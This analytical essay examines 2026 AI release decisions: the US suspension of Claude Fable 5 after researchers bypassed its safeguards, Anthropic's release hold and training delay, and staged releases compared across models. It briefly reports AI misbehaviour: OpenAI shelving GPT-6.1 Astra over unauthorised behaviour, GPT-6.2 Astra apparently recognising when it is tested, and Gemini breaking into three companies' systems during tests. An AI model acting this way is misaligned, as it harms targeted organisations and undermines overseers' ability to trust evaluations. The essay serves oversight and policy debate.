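On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

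Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The government used its export powers rather than its order of 2 June, which had just ruled out compulsory approval. The 60 days for setting up the voluntary review had barely begun.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. It says the demonstration Anthropic had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It adds that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a way to switch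 them off broadly. Anthropic said that narrow failures were unavoidable with current methods and that recalling a model for one would stop almost every new release in the industry.

The Center for AI Safety makes the best case for the government's position. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, they would have something close to Mythos 5.

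These arguments depend on how much of the blocked ability the Amazon method unlocked. Anthropic said it only produced help that people could get from GPT-5.5, in which case withdrawing Fable protected almost nobody. If it instead gave access to most of what Mythos could do, three days was already too long. The government published nothing that would let an outsider judge. There was also no agreed scale for measuring such a failure, though Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began working on one after the dispute.

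The directive was unpopular with many experts. Tech Jack Solutions says that researchers signed open letters calling for the models' return, and that on 18 June House members from both parties demanded the legal justification for the directive.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that some American organisations had already got Mythos 5 back under a separate approval. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, but it went only to a short list of known users. That restriction is itself a safeguard, and apparently one that the government trusted more than Anthropic's classifiers.

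### Who should decide

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although four weeks earlier the president had signed an order that disclaimed any power of approval. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI could in principle refuse, but it had just seen what had happened to Fable.

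A developer knows its model best and can act within hours, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but it loses money whenever it delays a release. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it may misjudge the risk. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it.

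Anthropic accepts in principle that government should have this power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Two days later, the government reversed the release of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's support for the power is consistent with its position on that directive, because it wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and the directive had neither. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for authority "with teeth" but also warns against overly broad regulatory power.

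It is less clear how much power Anthropic wants to give the government. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October. The draft would let only the Commerce Department act, and the department would first have to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Anthropic's account of the flaws the Amazon method found is right, the Fable directive would have failed this test. Action against most harm that builds up slowly in private conversations would also fail, because nobody could show that the harm was imminent.

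By 30 November Amodei was asking for much more, including "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations that they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The plan was still a proposal at the end of 2026, but if Congress made it law, the government would no longer need to stretch export controls to cover a chatbot.

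### Astra, Argon and a model that OpenAI shelved

In the autumn, developers made most of the decisions about releases. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. It had rated the model's cyber abilities Critical, the highest level in its own framework. OpenAI's launch page says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. This is much the same design as Fable and Mythos.

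Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, according to the technology site 9to5Google. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

OpenAI stopped altogether with GPT-6.1 Astra, which developers rarely do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says that OpenAI acted on safety concerns from its own researchers. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

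GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November, so OpenAI's customers waited only weeks for a more capable model. The delay may have been long enough to fix the problem, but there are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

### Anthropic's hold on new models

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence. Many reports confused this hold with a separate six-week delay in training. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the release of Anthropic's latest model was delayed by six weeks, although the passage he quotes from Amodei gives no length for the hold.

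Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic took these steps as a first move towards the law he wants. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, keeps them apart:

| Anthropic's measure | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Sale of all current models | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough; no date |
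| Pretraining, the first and general stage of training, of the next frontier model moves from November to January | Smaller research projects | January, or later if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security |
| Limited use of one frontier model by Anthropic's own staff | Testing, and work on monitoring and controls | No date given |
| No use of a new frontier model for research into more capable models | Work on safety and security | 14 days after training |

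The hold on releases is narrower than a pause in development. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. Amodei does not name the models. He says the misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models need. The hold began before he announced it. A pause on "general" release would still allow Anthropic to give a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

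The company released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Rojas found both still listed on 1 December and nothing withdrawn, so a customer would have noticed no change.

Amodei says no safety incident caused the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, or getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others.

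He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead. But he admits in a footnote that the smaller research projects will recover some of that time.

The 14-day rule addresses another danger, the risk that a new model might help build its successor before anyone understands it. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own rule is an experiment, and its much shorter period suggests that the company would find the longer wait difficult.

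Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because a major share index was adding Anthropic the same day and index funds had to buy its shares.

### Checking a company's own pause

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay had happened. Outsiders had not seen a plan to start in November and will not see training start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough.

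The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares. In it, Anthropic said on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and five weeks later the essay presented much the same delay as leadership on safety.

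Anthropic's reasons are harder to check than its dates. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggests that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a virtue. No direct evidence supports this, but outsiders can't tell a late project from a voluntary delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

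The hold on general release is a little easier to check, because everyone would know it had ended if Anthropic released a new frontier model. But outsiders can't see whether Anthropic has a finished model that it would otherwise have launched, and a company with nothing ready to sell could announce a hold without giving anything up.

Anthropic has responded by letting in outside evaluators. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". They could check when training started, or which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody has said they will check the 14 days. Embedded evaluators will help the public only if they can report what they find, and Tech Trenches points out that when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research in November, Anthropic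 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

There is good reason to want such checks. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal had asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests the previous May. The break-ins happened before any public release, when outsiders depend completely on what the developer tells them.

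### Releases without a comparison group

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | What happened before wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The three larger versions | Nine months for the largest | Outside research on misuse and detection |
| GPT-3 | Access for people on the waiting list | About 17 months | OpenAI added a content filter and rules for customers |
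| GPT-4 | Access for everyone but testers and, later, Bing users | About seven months | Red teaming and more post-training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General access | Four months, by Amodei's count | Anthropic built the safeguards for Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | All access, on the government's orders | 19 days | The government examined the model with Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | The strongest cyber functions | No end date | A small group of testers has them |
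| Gemini 4 Argon | General access | The first part of the launch | Selected users had it first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | OpenAI shelved it | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | General access | No end date | Anthropic is improving its misuse classifiers |

Nobody can measure how much harm the stages prevented in these cases, because nobody has released one copy of a model in stages and an identical copy all at once. An A/B test compares two versions of a chatbot within one release, so it can't compare two ways of releasing it.

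It is also hard to tell whether a staged release has worked. Suppose that beforehand three explanations seem equally likely: the model is harmless, the model is dangerous but staging will prevent the harm, or the model is dangerous and staging won't help. If no harm follows, only the third is ruled out, and the other two are each 50% likely. More months without harm won't help distinguish them, because no harm is expected in either case.

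GPT-2 is the closest thing to a test of whether staged release prevents harm, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. If that model had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, misuse should have surged after November 2019, but it doesn't seem to have. There was probably little harm for the staged release to prevent, unless people used those nine months to prepare. The same check isn't possible for GPT-6.1 Astra or an unrestricted Mythos model, because the public never had access to either.

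The Fable 5 shutdown was a kind of accidental experiment. Everyone lost access on the same evening and regained it 19 days later, so any attacks that depended on the model should have stopped and then resumed. But the three days before the shutdown are too short to serve as a baseline, and attackers could use other models in the meantime. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks before, during and after the shutdown.

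A stage provides better evidence when it reveals a specific fault that the developer then fixes or limits, as the Bing preview did. GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold may be further examples, if the companies' accounts are right, but in both cases the developer found the problem before the public had the model. They therefore support careful internal testing but provide little evidence about the value of releasing a model to users gradually.

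It would also help if developers announced in advance what would make them stop a rollout. OpenAI said in 2019 that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans, but it did not say how much or what kind. Anthropic has not published the standard that its misuse classifiers must reach. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a later release means the safeguards have improved or the company has decided to stop waiting.
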